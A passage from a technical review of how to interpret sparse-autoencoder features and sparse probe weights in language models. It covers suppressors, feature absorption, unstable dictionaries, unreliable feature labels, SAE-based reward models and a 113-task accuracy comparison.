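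### What the weights do describe

Defenders of weights can reply that the weights still describe the probe correctly. The margin is the sum of the products, and if x₂ rises by one unit while x₁ stays the same, the margin falls by 1. Haufe and colleagues agree that suppressor weights aren't signs of a bad fit, since the classifier needs them to filter out noise. The weights are the right thing to look at for predicting or manipulating the probe. In the weapons example, padding a request with microbiology that fires x₂ but not x₁ would lower its score by as much as x₂ rises, because x₂ has a weight of −1.

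Wilming, Budding and colleagues separate two meanings of "important" that this reply and the criticism rely on. A feature can be important because it influences the classifier's decision, as every feature with a nonzero weight does in a linear model. It can also be important because it is statistically related to the target. They argue that people usually expect the second meaning from an explanation, and give a medical example. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease but has a different baseline in men and women, and the disease is equally common in both. A good classifier will use sex to correct for this difference, and a doctor who sees a large weight on sex may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor. Readers of a sparse probe may make much the same mistake, because when a feature has a label such as "polite closing", it is easy to interpret its weight as a fact about angry people.

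Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest a simpler solution, which is to interpret only a model's accuracy, not its weights. That is sensible when the question is whether the activations contain some information. But for sparse probes it means giving up a major advantage, their readable list of weights.

The pattern can also mislead, because it describes the score, including any noise left in it. In the last row of the four-probe table, the probe uses only x₁ and can't remove the distractor d, so its score varies with d. This gives x₂ a pattern entry of 0.5, although x₂ is unrelated to the concept and the probe doesn't use it. Because an inaccurate probe can have a very misleading pattern, Haufe and colleagues advise looking at a pattern only together with its classifier's accuracy.

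The pattern also has a positive entry for every feature that correlates positively with the concept, whatever the reason. If angry texts contain more exclamation marks, a feature for exclamation marks will have a positive entry in the pattern of any accurate anger probe trained on them, just as it has a positive difference in means. Haufe and colleagues don't regard this as an error, because the correlation is real, but they add that data analysis can't distinguish natural correlations from those created by the choice of stimuli. Testing whether an anger probe depends on exclamation marks requires angry texts without them and calm texts full of them.

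## How the training of sparse features limits what a weight can show

The theory of weights takes the features as given, but they are themselves learned through training. That training rewards accurate reconstruction and low total activity, whether or not the features match concepts a person would name. It favours a less readable set of features if that set reconstructs the activations just as well with less activity. Ma and colleagues argue that the same pressure favours surface cues that recur in a stable form. The resulting features miss some concepts and split others, and the weights of a probe that uses them can't correct all of these faults.

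### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, an SAE represents one concept with several narrower features. Chanin and colleagues studied it with the task of identifying a token's first letter, which has a clear answer for every token. They trained a dense probe for each letter on Gemma-2-2B, then looked for the sparse features whose encoder directions were most similar to the probe's. In one SAE, the probe for L had two such features, one that fires on tokens starting with a lower-case l and one that fires on tokens starting with a capital L.

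A two-way split does little harm, since a sparse probe can give both features a positive weight. Finer splits can distort the selection of features, which happens before the weights are fitted. Suppose an ideal anger feature would fire at 1.0 on every angry text and on no others. The SAE instead has five features, one for each kind of anger, and each fires at 1.0 on a different fifth of the angry texts. Each has a difference in means of 0.2. A feature for exclamation marks that fires at 1.0 on 70% of the angry texts and 20% of the calm ones has a difference of 0.5, so it ranks above all five. Cohen's d gives the same order, at about 1.2 against 0.7. A probe limited to one feature would then rely on punctuation, even though the five anger features together identify every angry text.

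Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature looks right on most examples but stays at zero where a more specific feature fires. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model adds one direction to every token that starts with S and a second direction to the word "short", and the two directions are at right angles and have length 1. Two separate features rebuild the activation for "short" with a total activity (each feature's value times the length of its direction) of 2. A single feature whose direction is the sum of the two rebuilds it equally well with a total activity of √2, about 1.41. Training therefore tends to put the S direction inside the "short" feature and switch off the general feature for that word.

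Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known features, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rare features fire only when the common one did. The SAE's unit for the common feature stopped firing on inputs where both were present, a fifth of the inputs containing the common feature, and the rare feature's unit combined both features' directions.

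The same pattern appears in Gemma. Feature 6510 of one SAE looks like a detector for "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of firings that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases on which the detector fires.) It doesn't fire on the token "short", although the model can spell that word and the dense probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires there instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly and so adds a similar amount of the S direction. Zeroing feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for S far more than zeroing any other feature. After the researchers removed the S direction from feature 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

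On the token "short", feature 1085 is the feature that represents "starts with S", so a positive weight on it would be justified in a sparse probe for that concept. Someone who reads the feature's label, the word "short", might mistakenly dismiss it as a surface cue.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and found more of it in sparser SAEs and those with more features. They count a case only if all of the letter's own features are at zero and one other feature has a clearly dominant effect, so their rate is probably an underestimate. Their method also can't measure absorption after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token.

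### The evidential value of a silent feature

If a feature fires on a share r of texts with the concept and a share q of texts without it, firing multiplies the odds that the concept is present by r/q, and not firing multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − q). With r = 0.8 and q = 0.01, firing multiplies the odds by 80, while not firing divides them by about 5. If r is 0.5 instead, not firing only halves the odds. The sparser SAEs in the first-letter experiments tended to have features with high precision and low recall.

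These figures are averages over texts, but absorption concentrates the misses on particular words or subtypes. In the anger probe, the SAE might have a separate feature for one common swear word and leave the insults feature at zero on it. Every furious complaint whose only insult is that word would then score −0.8, the same as the bus timetable. If the training texts contain few such complaints, the fitted probe will probably give little or no weight to the swear word's own feature.

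Adding the more specific features to the probe recovers some missed cases but can also add false ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) revisits the first-letter task with 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and about 169,000 tokens. In one TopK SAE, the feature that best covers the letter s misses 682 tokens that start with s. On 306 of them, a feature for the fragment "st" fires instead, but it also fires on "estanding", which doesn't start with s. Across the SAEs, about half of the tokens on which absorbing features fire start with some other letter. The general feature is also less general than it looks, since it seems to respond to an s near the start of a token.

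In the TopK SAEs, the general feature scored above zero on most of the tokens it missed, but it was cut because other features scored higher. Whether it fired therefore depended on what else was active. As the number of active features rose, the general feature went from firing on 41% of the specific feature's tokens to 99%, but in the densest SAEs the features had become broad enough to respond to several concepts.

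A change of context can also switch features off. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the noun's features in sentences such as "This is a shovel" before and after adding up to five compatible adjectives, such as "yellow". Typically 20–60% of the noun's original features stopped firing, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. Absorption may account for some of this, but SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed broadly similar losses.

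The result shows that a zero can have a cause unrelated to the concept. It doesn't establish that a feature for shovels in particular becomes inactive, since the lost features may represent other things. The lost features also had slightly lower interpretability scores than the features that stayed. Among those that had been active at an earlier layer, about 80% were close to zero on the noun before the SAE applied its threshold, and few were strongly negative. The SAE outputs zero in either case, so a probe can't distinguish a feature that just missed its threshold from one for which the activation points the opposite way.

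### Features without a negative side

Many properties have two opposite directions. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pressure that is too high or too low. If p is the deviation from normal pressure, a single signed feature could hold p itself. A standard SAE's features cannot be negative, so it has to use two, high = max(0, p) and low = max(0, −p), with opposite decoder directions. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the common SAE designs from one optimisation framework and shows that they share this constraint.

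A probe that tracks p needs a weight of +1 on high and −1 on low. The negative weight on low covers the other half of the concept's axis, unlike a suppressor's negative weight, which cancels noise, but the two look the same in a list of weights. The contrast set determines whether the negative weight on low appears. If a researcher trains a probe for "pressure too high" against texts about normal pressure, the low feature hardly fires and gets no useful weight. High is zero both in a report of dangerously low pressure and in a report of normal pressure, so the probe gives them the same margin.

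The constraint also helps a probe for "pressure is abnormal", which can give both features positive weights. A single weight on p could not have the same effect.

Zhu and colleagues propose an SAE, AbsTopK, that keeps the k values of largest magnitude whatever their sign. They trained it on four models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B, and report lower reconstruction error than non-negative SAEs at most sparsity levels and better results on probing and steering tasks. In sentences that differ by one word, one of its features is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". They also changed models' activations to steer them towards safer behaviour. At one layer of Qwen3-4B, this raised the score on the safety benchmark HarmBench from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK and to 78.2 with TopK. Steering with a difference-in-means direction computed from labelled examples raised it to 80.6 and did slightly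 better than AbsTopK in the other three comparisons.

One pair of words is weak evidence that the two sides of a signed feature usually mean opposite things. Wieciech and colleagues tested this with their own signed SAE at three sites in each of two models. With half as many features as a non-negative SAE, it explained at least as much of the variance or fell short by at most 0.025. But a blinded audit rarely found a nameable opposition between the two sides of a feature. The same was true of the baselines, including pairs of non-negative features with almost opposite directions. One of the signed features contrasts "Parent Revolution" with Murdoch-owned media.

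If a signed feature represents one topic when positive and an unrelated topic when negative, a positive weight on it would count the first topic for the concept and the second against it. Signed features could therefore make a list of weights shorter without making it easier to interpret. With ordinary SAEs, two selected features may have opposite directions and opposite weights even though their labels don't describe opposites.

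### Different dictionaries for the same activations

The features an SAE learns also depend on how many the researcher chooses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, by moving features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction when added, so they held information it lacked. Others overlapped with features it already had and were useful only as replacements. Many of these were narrower versions of one existing feature, but some combined several existing features.

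Their illustration uses objects with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and the sparsity penalty favours this because each object then activates only one feature. A probe for "blue" needs one weight on the small SAE but three on the large one, for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles. If the training examples contain no blue triangles, the blue-triangle feature gets no weight and the large SAE's probe later misses every blue triangle, even though both probes could have perfect accuracy on the training examples.

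Leask and colleagues also trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. It split a feature for Einstein into components such as scientist, Germany and famous person. They consider the choice of SAE size subjective and recommend trying several.

Even at a fixed size, the features an SAE learns depend on the random seed used to initialise training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B and changed only the seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with the older L1 penalty at the same sparsity. If the features of a 16-feature probe were typical, only about five would have a counterpart in an SAE trained with a different seed.

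That estimate may be too pessimistic for a probe. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features that don't reappear across training runs have weak individual effects on the model, so the useful features a probe selects may be more stable than average. It also found that the unstable features concentrate in low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear, which means different runs find the same subspaces but divide them along different axes.

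A probe's weights can differ between two SAEs while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose one SAE has features a and b, where a is never smaller than b on the texts being tested, and b alone indicates the concept. A second SAE covers the same plane with u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. All four values are non-negative, and b = (u − v)/√2. The weights are 0 and 1 on the first SAE and about 0.71 and −0.71 on the second. Both probes give every text the same margin and have the same L2 penalty, but only the second has a negative weight. Comparing their margins text by text would show that the probes agree even though their weights differ.

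Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tried to make the features more reproducible. An ordinary SAE computes its feature values in one pass through the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, instead solves a small optimisation problem for every activation and penalises features that fire together and point in similar directions. They matched ConSDL features between runs by direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between matched directions and an average correlation of 0.78 between matched values. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six SAE designs, and 1.9% and 13.3% above the best design on each measure. The tests covered two small language models and two vision models, and ConSDL needs more computation than an ordinary SAE.

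Probe accuracy hardly changed with the consistency of the features. Choi and colleagues fitted probes with one or five features to the two language models on 113 classification tasks. For every design, the standard deviation of the average AUC over three seeds rounded to 0.00. With five features on Pythia-160M, ConSDL scored 0.78 and the less consistent TopK SAE scored 0.80. These averages can hide changes on single tasks, but they give no sign that reproducible accuracy requires reproducible features. To interpret the weights, a researcher would need to refit the probe on SAEs with other seeds and sizes and see which features return.

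### When one feature can separate a concept

Some concepts have a shape in activation space that no single feature can match, however the SAE is trained. In an SAE with the max(0, ·) rule, a feature fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples and prove that one feature can separate it from the rest exactly when the convex hull of the examples with the concept doesn't touch the convex hull of those without it. In two dimensions, the convex hull of a set of points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

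If a concept is detected by several features firing together, a weaker condition is enough than for a single feature. No example without the concept may lie in, or arbitrarily close to, the convex hull of the examples with it. Different features can then exclude neighbours on different sides, so a concept surrounded by others may meet this condition even if it fails the one for a single feature. Both results concern whether suitable features could exist, not whether training finds them.

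In experiments on artificial two-dimensional data, one feature identified a surrounded concept with an F1 of 0.405, and seven features together reached 0.887. On image embeddings, using five features instead of one raised the F1 for photographs of tench, a fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. The gain for one-star Yelp reviews was smaller, from 0.541 with one feature to 0.590 with three.

Each added feature can also exclude true cases. In very sparse SAEs, different features cover different parts of a concept, and requiring several to fire typically lowered F1 from the start. At intermediate sparsity, F1 rose and then fell. In dense SAEs it rose slowly, because the features were broad and it took many of them to exclude examples without the concept.

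Zhang and colleagues required all the chosen features to fire, but a margin can use a looser rule. With three features that are each either 0 or 1 and have a weight of 1, a constant of −2.5 requires all three to fire, −1.5 requires at least two, and −0.5 requires at least one. If each feature fires independently on 90% of texts with the concept and 20% of the others, the three rules give these results:

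| Constant | Rule | True cases kept | Other texts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | all three fire | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| −1.5 | at least two fire | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| −0.5 | at least one fires | 99.9% | 48.8% |

The weights are identical in all three rows, so they can't be used to tell which rule the probe applies. The features also don't need to be specific to the concept. Each fires on a fifth of the other texts, and its label may describe something those texts share, but it can still supply a boundary the probe needs.

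## Reading fitted weights through feature labels

Reading a sparse probe through its feature labels works only if each weight reflects the concept and each label describes what its feature responds to in the texts being probed. A hobbyist and a team at Anthropic have each published such a reading, with different results.

### A probe for AI and computers

The hobbyist's probe for AI and computers uses activations from Gemma 2 2B. Of its 82 features, 48 have positive weights and 34 have negative ones. The printed summary lists the top positive features under "what the concept IS" and the top negative ones under "what the concept is NOT". The hobbyist reduces this to a formula: AI is roughly technology plus code, minus emotions and superstitions.

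Some of the features fit that reading better than others:

| Feature label (shortened) | Weight |
|---|---|
| innovation and technology development | +0.0474 |
| software architecture and frameworks | +0.0261 |
| laws and legal concepts | +0.0144 |
| artificial intelligence and its applications | +0.0129 |
| trains and railways | +0.0087 |
| humanity and human characteristics | +0.0080 |
| technical processes and methodologies | −0.0138 |
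| relationships and emotional complexities | −0.0155 |
| fortune cookies and superstitions | −0.0155 |
| "Blas" and "laser" | −0.0213 |

The feature labelled "artificial intelligence" ranks only twelfth by weight magnitude. Human characteristics count towards AI and technical processes count against it, the reverse of what the formula predicts.

The negative weight on relationships plausibly comes from the contrast set, which pairs sentences about language models generating text or understanding language with sentences about authors writing novels and translators understanding foreign languages. A feature for human relationships could easily fire more on the sentences about people. In that case, the weight reflects the decision to contrast AI with human activities, and the same feature would probably not get a negative weight if the contrast sentences were about rivers and volcanoes. The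 weight also doesn't show that relationships are unrelated to the concept. A story about a man who falls in love with a chatbot is about AI, but the love affair would lower its score on this probe.

The weight on the fortune-cookie feature is harder to explain, since students, authors and translators have no obvious link to superstition. The label may describe only the feature's strongest activations, while the probe relies on weak ones in ordinary sentences. The feature may also be a suppressor, or its weight may be an accident of fitting 82 weights to about a hundred texts. Listing the training sentences on which the feature fires would test the label, computing its activation pattern would help to identify a suppressor, and refitting the probe on other pairs would test whether the weight arose by chance.

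The weight's effect also depends on the feature's scale, which the author doesn't report. An activation of 10 divides the odds by about 1.17, and an activation of 100 divides them by about 4.7.

The author also steered the model by adding up the decoder directions of all 82 features, each multiplied by its weight, and pushing the model's activations strongly in the opposite direction. Gemma then described itself as "a woman of the sea", though it still answered yes when asked whether it was an AI. The author attributes the change to the emotional features. But the intervention moved all 82 directions together, and the author reports no comparison with a random direction of the same size, so the result can't confirm any single label.

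In the fortune cookie case, the author claims only that the list shows where to look, not that it establishes whether the probe or the feature is wrong.

### A feature for academic formatting

Bricken and colleagues found a fault in their data by following up a suspicious weight. They had trained classifiers for harmful biology prompts on synthetic examples. A feature that fires on instructions about academic formatting often had a large negative weight in these classifiers, so it counted towards "harmless". This was suspicious because formatting instructions have no obvious bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

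They therefore counted how often the feature fired. In the first three synthetic datasets, it fired on 10–15% of the prompts, and a strong majority of those were harmless. Suppose a balanced set has 1,000 prompts and the feature fires on 120 of them, 96 harmless and 24 harmful. A classifier using only this feature would lower the margin by about 1.55 whenever the feature fired. That weight would be right for those prompts, but not in a setting where requests for academic formatting are no more likely to be harmless than other requests.

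Bricken and colleagues then set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on the synthetic datasets except the fourth and fifth, and the effect on human-written prompts was neutral. They infer that several of the datasets share the same spurious correlation. Removing a shortcut lowers the score when the test data has the same flaw as the training data. The neutral result on human-written prompts fits this explanation. Without the counts, the drop might have suggested that the feature carries real information about harm.

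Both the sparse classifier and a dense classifier trained on the raw activations misclassified text that activates this feature. The dense classifier had no readable list of weights that might have exposed the weakness. Bricken and colleagues consider features particularly well suited to finding spurious correlations, because neurons are harder to interpret and word counts miss abstract properties. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, like results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

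The label was useful here because it looked out of place. The evidence against the dataset came from counting which prompts activated the feature, so the label only had to be good enough to lead to that count. Peng and colleagues defend this kind of use in general, arguing that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts a researcher could not have named in advance than to acting on known ones. They include spurious correlations in existing predictive models among the things to look for.

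Going from a label to the underlying texts can be difficult, however. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, had five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability browse a news classifier's features with a tool that showed the few words around each feature's strongest activation. The students said these snippets were sometimes too short to show what a feature meant. They also couldn't tell whether the classifier had made a mistake or the article had the wrong topic label. Copying a snippet into the tool's test box didn't always reproduce the activation, because words elsewhere in the article had influenced it. Some students also doubted the SAE's quality. This was a small pilot, but the problem with snippets applies to any label written from short excerpts.

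### When the labels look right

Inspection exposed the formatting shortcut because formatting sounds irrelevant to biological harm. A shortcut with a relevant-sounding label is easier to miss. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features that separate good reasoning from bad. They took 2,000 solutions from a reinforcement learning run, half with high rewards and half with low, and trained an SAE on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed these solutions.

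Some features clearly separated the two groups, and the two that were interpreted had labels that sounded appropriate. One fires on symbolic mathematics, and the other is associated with procedural and evaluative words such as "think" and "formula", though it also fires on common function words. Someone who saw only these labels might conclude that the SAE had found features of good reasoning.

But the groups also differed in form. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones, and the median lengths were 1,211 and 453 words, respectively. A classifier using only length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was closed reached an AUC of 0.70. One based on word and phrase frequencies reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. An existing SAE trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups,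 so Nagilla and colleagues attribute the clear separation to fitting their own SAE and selecting its features on the same data.

They conclude that the difference is mostly whether a solution is complete. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. The AUC of 0.70 has a spread of ±0.20, and the word-based classifier still scored 0.83 in cross-validation after they removed digits and answer-formatting terms, so some other difference in vocabulary remains. But a classifier with no access to the model's activations can tell the groups apart, so features that do the same are not evidence of reasoning quality, whatever their labels.

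### Signed weights in reward models

Some working reward models now use signed feature weights. A reward model is trained to give higher scores to the chatbot answers people prefer, and developers use those scores to train the chatbot. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SARM, a reward model whose score is the margin of a sparse probe at the final token of the answer. SARM leaves out the probe's constant, which would cancel when comparing two answers.

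GPT-4o wrote the labels from texts that activated each feature. A feature labelled "calculations and programming" has a weight of +8.01 × 10⁻⁴ and one labelled "ethical considerations" has +7.06 × 10⁻⁴, while "derogatory and offensive" has −8.28 × 10⁻⁴. Zhang, Shi and colleagues also classified features by whether their activations correlate with human preferences. In the examples they print, each feature's weight has the same sign as its correlation. This check is useful because a suppressor's weight and correlation can differ in sign.

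The example texts support the labels less well. One of the three examples for "ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another offers to discuss equality and respect instead, as an assistant might after declining a request. The label "an assistant's polite closing line" would fit both at least as well, and the positive weight would then mean that courtesy raises the model's score. The examples for "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about three nationalities in a bar and advice to live frugally and change address often. GPT-4o's explanation nevertheless reports no significant deviations from the theme.

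Zhang, Shi and colleagues then tested whether changing a weight changes the score as intended. They chose the feature most strongly associated with safe answers in a preference dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. In a second benchmark, scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed for everything else. They take this as evidence that the features are interpretable and give causal control over the model's preferences.

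The experiment shows control over the score, but the score is a sum, so increasing a positive weight must raise it wherever the feature fires and nowhere else. The experiment's new finding is that this feature fires mostly on safe answers in new data. A feature for polite refusal phrases could produce the same result.

Another reward model, *SparseRM* (2025), takes its feature labels from Neuronpedia. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, four of its top ten features have labels directly related to judging whether a statement is correct. The paper infers that the language model has developed internal mechanisms for such judgments. But one label on the list is "Negation or disagreement". True answers to TruthfulQA questions often deny a popular belief, so a negation feature could help pick them out without any judgment about truth.

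*SAFER* (2025) counts a feature as safety-related only if it gets the highest rating, 5, for relevance to safety. Every label on the resulting list seems to belong there. An audit based on this list would miss an academic-formatting feature with a large weight, because the feature would get a low relevance rating.

### Testing the label without the feature

If a label is accurate, someone who has only the label should be able to make the same predictions as someone who has the feature. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They trained SAEs on text embeddings, each a single vector representing a whole text, and used an L1-penalised regression to select 20 features that predicted an outcome. The outcomes were which of two headlines for an article got more clicks, the party of a speaker in the US Congress, and the star rating of a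 restaurant review.

GPT-4o wrote several candidate labels for each feature, and the researchers kept the one that a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, could use most accurately to tell strong activations from weak ones. This step tests only whether the label describes the feature. For the final test, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini mark held-out texts using only the labels, not the features, and fitted a regression from those marks to the outcome. Of the 60 labels across the three datasets, 45 had statistically significant weights.

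For example, headlines that mention surprise or shock got more clicks, and headlines with a question for the reader got fewer. The other 15 labels may have been inaccurate, overlapped with other labels, or had effects too small to detect.

Movva, Peng and colleagues also derive a bound on how much predictive power a label can lose. Let S be the size of the difference in average outcome between texts with and without some property, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a feature Z and a label Ẑ,

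|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − q) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

where q is the lower of two rates: how often the feature fires when the concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the feature fires. An accurate label therefore predicts about as well as its feature. But the bound is weak for small effects. Suppose the feature and the concept each occur in 5% of texts and q is 0.8. The right-hand side is then about 0.21. If the feature's own difference is 0.16, the bound doesn't guarantee that the label predicts anything at all; for that, q would have to exceed about 0.85. The significant headline labels had differences between 0.09 and 0.26, so testing the labels on new texts was necessary.

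In one of the experiments with known answers, the outcome was whether a Wikipedia article belonged to any of five topics chosen in advance. Two of the five labels matched a topic exactly, and the other three had the wrong scope. For example, one label was New York state highways when the topic was roads throughout the Northeast, and another was historical battles when the topic included only battles since 1800. The average F1 between the articles marked as fitting the labels and those in the true topics was 0.58. Such errors are hard to spot when nobody knows the right answer, because the label still sounds sensible.

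For the congressional speeches, Movva, Peng and colleagues also tested whether the labels helped predict party beyond known differences in wording. An earlier study had identified 300 short phrases typical of one party or the other. Counts of those phrases alone predicted party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant labels from a larger run raised it to 0.74. After controlling for the phrases, 28 of the 33 labels remained significant. The phrases therefore don't fully explain the labels' association with party, but other surface cues might.

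*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) applies such controls earlier, so that they affect which features the regression selects. The researcher still has to think of the confounding property first. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that methods that generate many hypotheses need statistical tests that account for how many are tested, because some will fit by chance.

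### Accurate labels with misleading interpretations

The obvious conclusion from a fitted weight and its feature label can be wrong even when both are correct. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied the method to seven datasets in which people chose between two chatbot answers. For each dataset, they trained a small SAE on the difference between the two answers' embeddings. Each SAE has 32 features, about four of which are active on a given pair. The sign of a feature's value indicates which answer has more of the property.

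Each feature's weight came from its own logistic regression, with the difference in length as the only control. A feature therefore can't get weight by cancelling noise in another feature, and the sign of its weight shows whether people tended to choose answers with more of the property, at equal length. But a feature can get weight because of another feature that usually accompanies it. One case was checked for this. Users of LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots, tended to vote against answers that avoided sexual content. That preference persisted after controlling for refusals, and after excluding every pair of answers that contained one.

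To check the labels, they had a language model judge which answer in each of 300 held-out pairs showed more of the labelled property. They kept a label only if these judgments correlated significantly with the feature's values after correcting for multiple tests. This threshold is low. If the correction counts all 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 passes, which is about 3% of the variance. Significance alone therefore doesn't show that a label describes its feature well, though many labels may have had much higher correlations.

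Two further checks compared the labels with human judgments. In one dataset, annotators had explained some of their choices in writing. When a language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the feature labels, 60.4% matched at least one of the four active features, while 33.3% matched at least one of four random inactive features. Three outside researchers rated 47 predictive features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. These ratings measure whether the descriptions make sense to experts, and even an inaccurate description can make sense.

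A feature's label can suggest the wrong reason for its weight. In the Community Alignment dataset, a feature for answers that emphasise sustainability was associated with a predicted win rate 34 percentage points lower. This seems to be because annotators were rejecting digressions, not because they didn't care about the environment. When Movva, Milli and colleagues read the examples, sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, and 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

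Another label passed a more demanding test. On LMArena, the feature with the largest effect was refusal of the user's request, which lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points. The examples with large values were mostly correct refusals of toxic requests, and the competing answers often complied. If the label was right, reversing the recorded preferences on those examples should make a reward model safer. Reversing the 1,000 examples with the largest values raised accuracy on a safety benchmark from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, without a clear loss on other skills. This probably would not have happened if the label were wrong. The result supports the label for the feature's strongest activations but provides little evidence about the weaker ones.

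The signs also changed between datasets. For this comparison, a language model judged the same properties in 10,000 pairs from each dataset, so the differences can't come from SAEs learning different features. Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Movva, Milli and colleagues describe their labels as only a starting point and recommend reading examples across the whole range of a feature's values before drawing conclusions.

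## Accuracy comparisons across many datasets

Comparing probes' accuracy tests sparse features without relying on an interpretation of their labels. If the features match concepts better than raw coordinates do, a probe limited to a few of them has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in its training texts. It should be more accurate than a dense probe when training texts are scarce, mislabelled or unlike the test texts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this prediction on 113 classification tasks and found no consistent advantage for sparse probes in any of these conditions.

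### The 113-dataset comparison

Each task is a binary classification, such as whether a tweet expresses happiness, an athlete plays basketball, a New York location is in Manhattan, or a headline ran on the front page. The prompts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the test sets average 1,945 examples. The main experiments use layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the dense baselines did best on average. They use SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features.

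The sparse probes were L1-penalised logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features with the largest difference in means at the last token. The baselines were five kinds of classifier on the raw activations: L2-penalised logistic regression (the usual dense probe), logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. L2-penalised logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

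Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much a researcher would gain from having sparse probes available in addition to baseline methods. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the sparse probes added, and took the difference in test AUC as the gain. They call this design a "quiver of arrows".

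Choosing between methods on validation data prevents luck from counting as improvement. Suppose two methods both have a true AUC of 0.80, and chance shifts each measured AUC independently by about 0.02. The higher measured AUC will average about 0.811, so adding a method that is no better seems to raise the AUC by 0.011. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels describe making the mistake of picking the winner by test AUC. Sparse probes then seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but the researchers couldn't reliably identify the winner in advance from validation data.

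With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Offering several sparse probes gives more chances to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck, but the best sparse probe also did worse on average than the best baseline when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two directly.

Sparse probes also gave no meaningful gain in test AUC when training data was scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. The scarce-data tests used 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. With only a few examples, the procedure mostly chose sparse probes, but this was because many methods had a perfect validation AUC and the tie-breaking rule favoured sparse ones. It also chose sparse probes more often when one class was much rarer.

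To test label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels. This also corrupted the validation data, so they compared a single 128-feature sparse probe directly with dense logistic regression, and the sparse probe again had no advantage on average. The results for scarce data, imbalance and noise were similar on Llama-3.1-8B, although a few tasks on that model favoured sparse probes under standard conditions.

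SAEs with more features active at once gave better probes, which fits the finding that sparser SAEs have more absorption. The total number of features hardly mattered. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, probe performance rose slightly with newer designs, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

A commenter on the post argued that a sparse probe could do worse than a dense probe even with an ideal SAE. The model might not represent the target concept linearly at layer 20, or the concept might be a combination of many simpler ones. In such cases, a dense probe can add up hundreds of weak correlates, but a sparse probe can use only a limited number of features. One reply agreed that the fixed layer somewhat favours dense probes, but doubted that it made a big difference. The objection limits what we can conclude about SAEs, since a sparse probe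 can do worse either because its features are poor or because the label doesn't match anything the model represents with a few features.

### Pooling and the strength of the baseline

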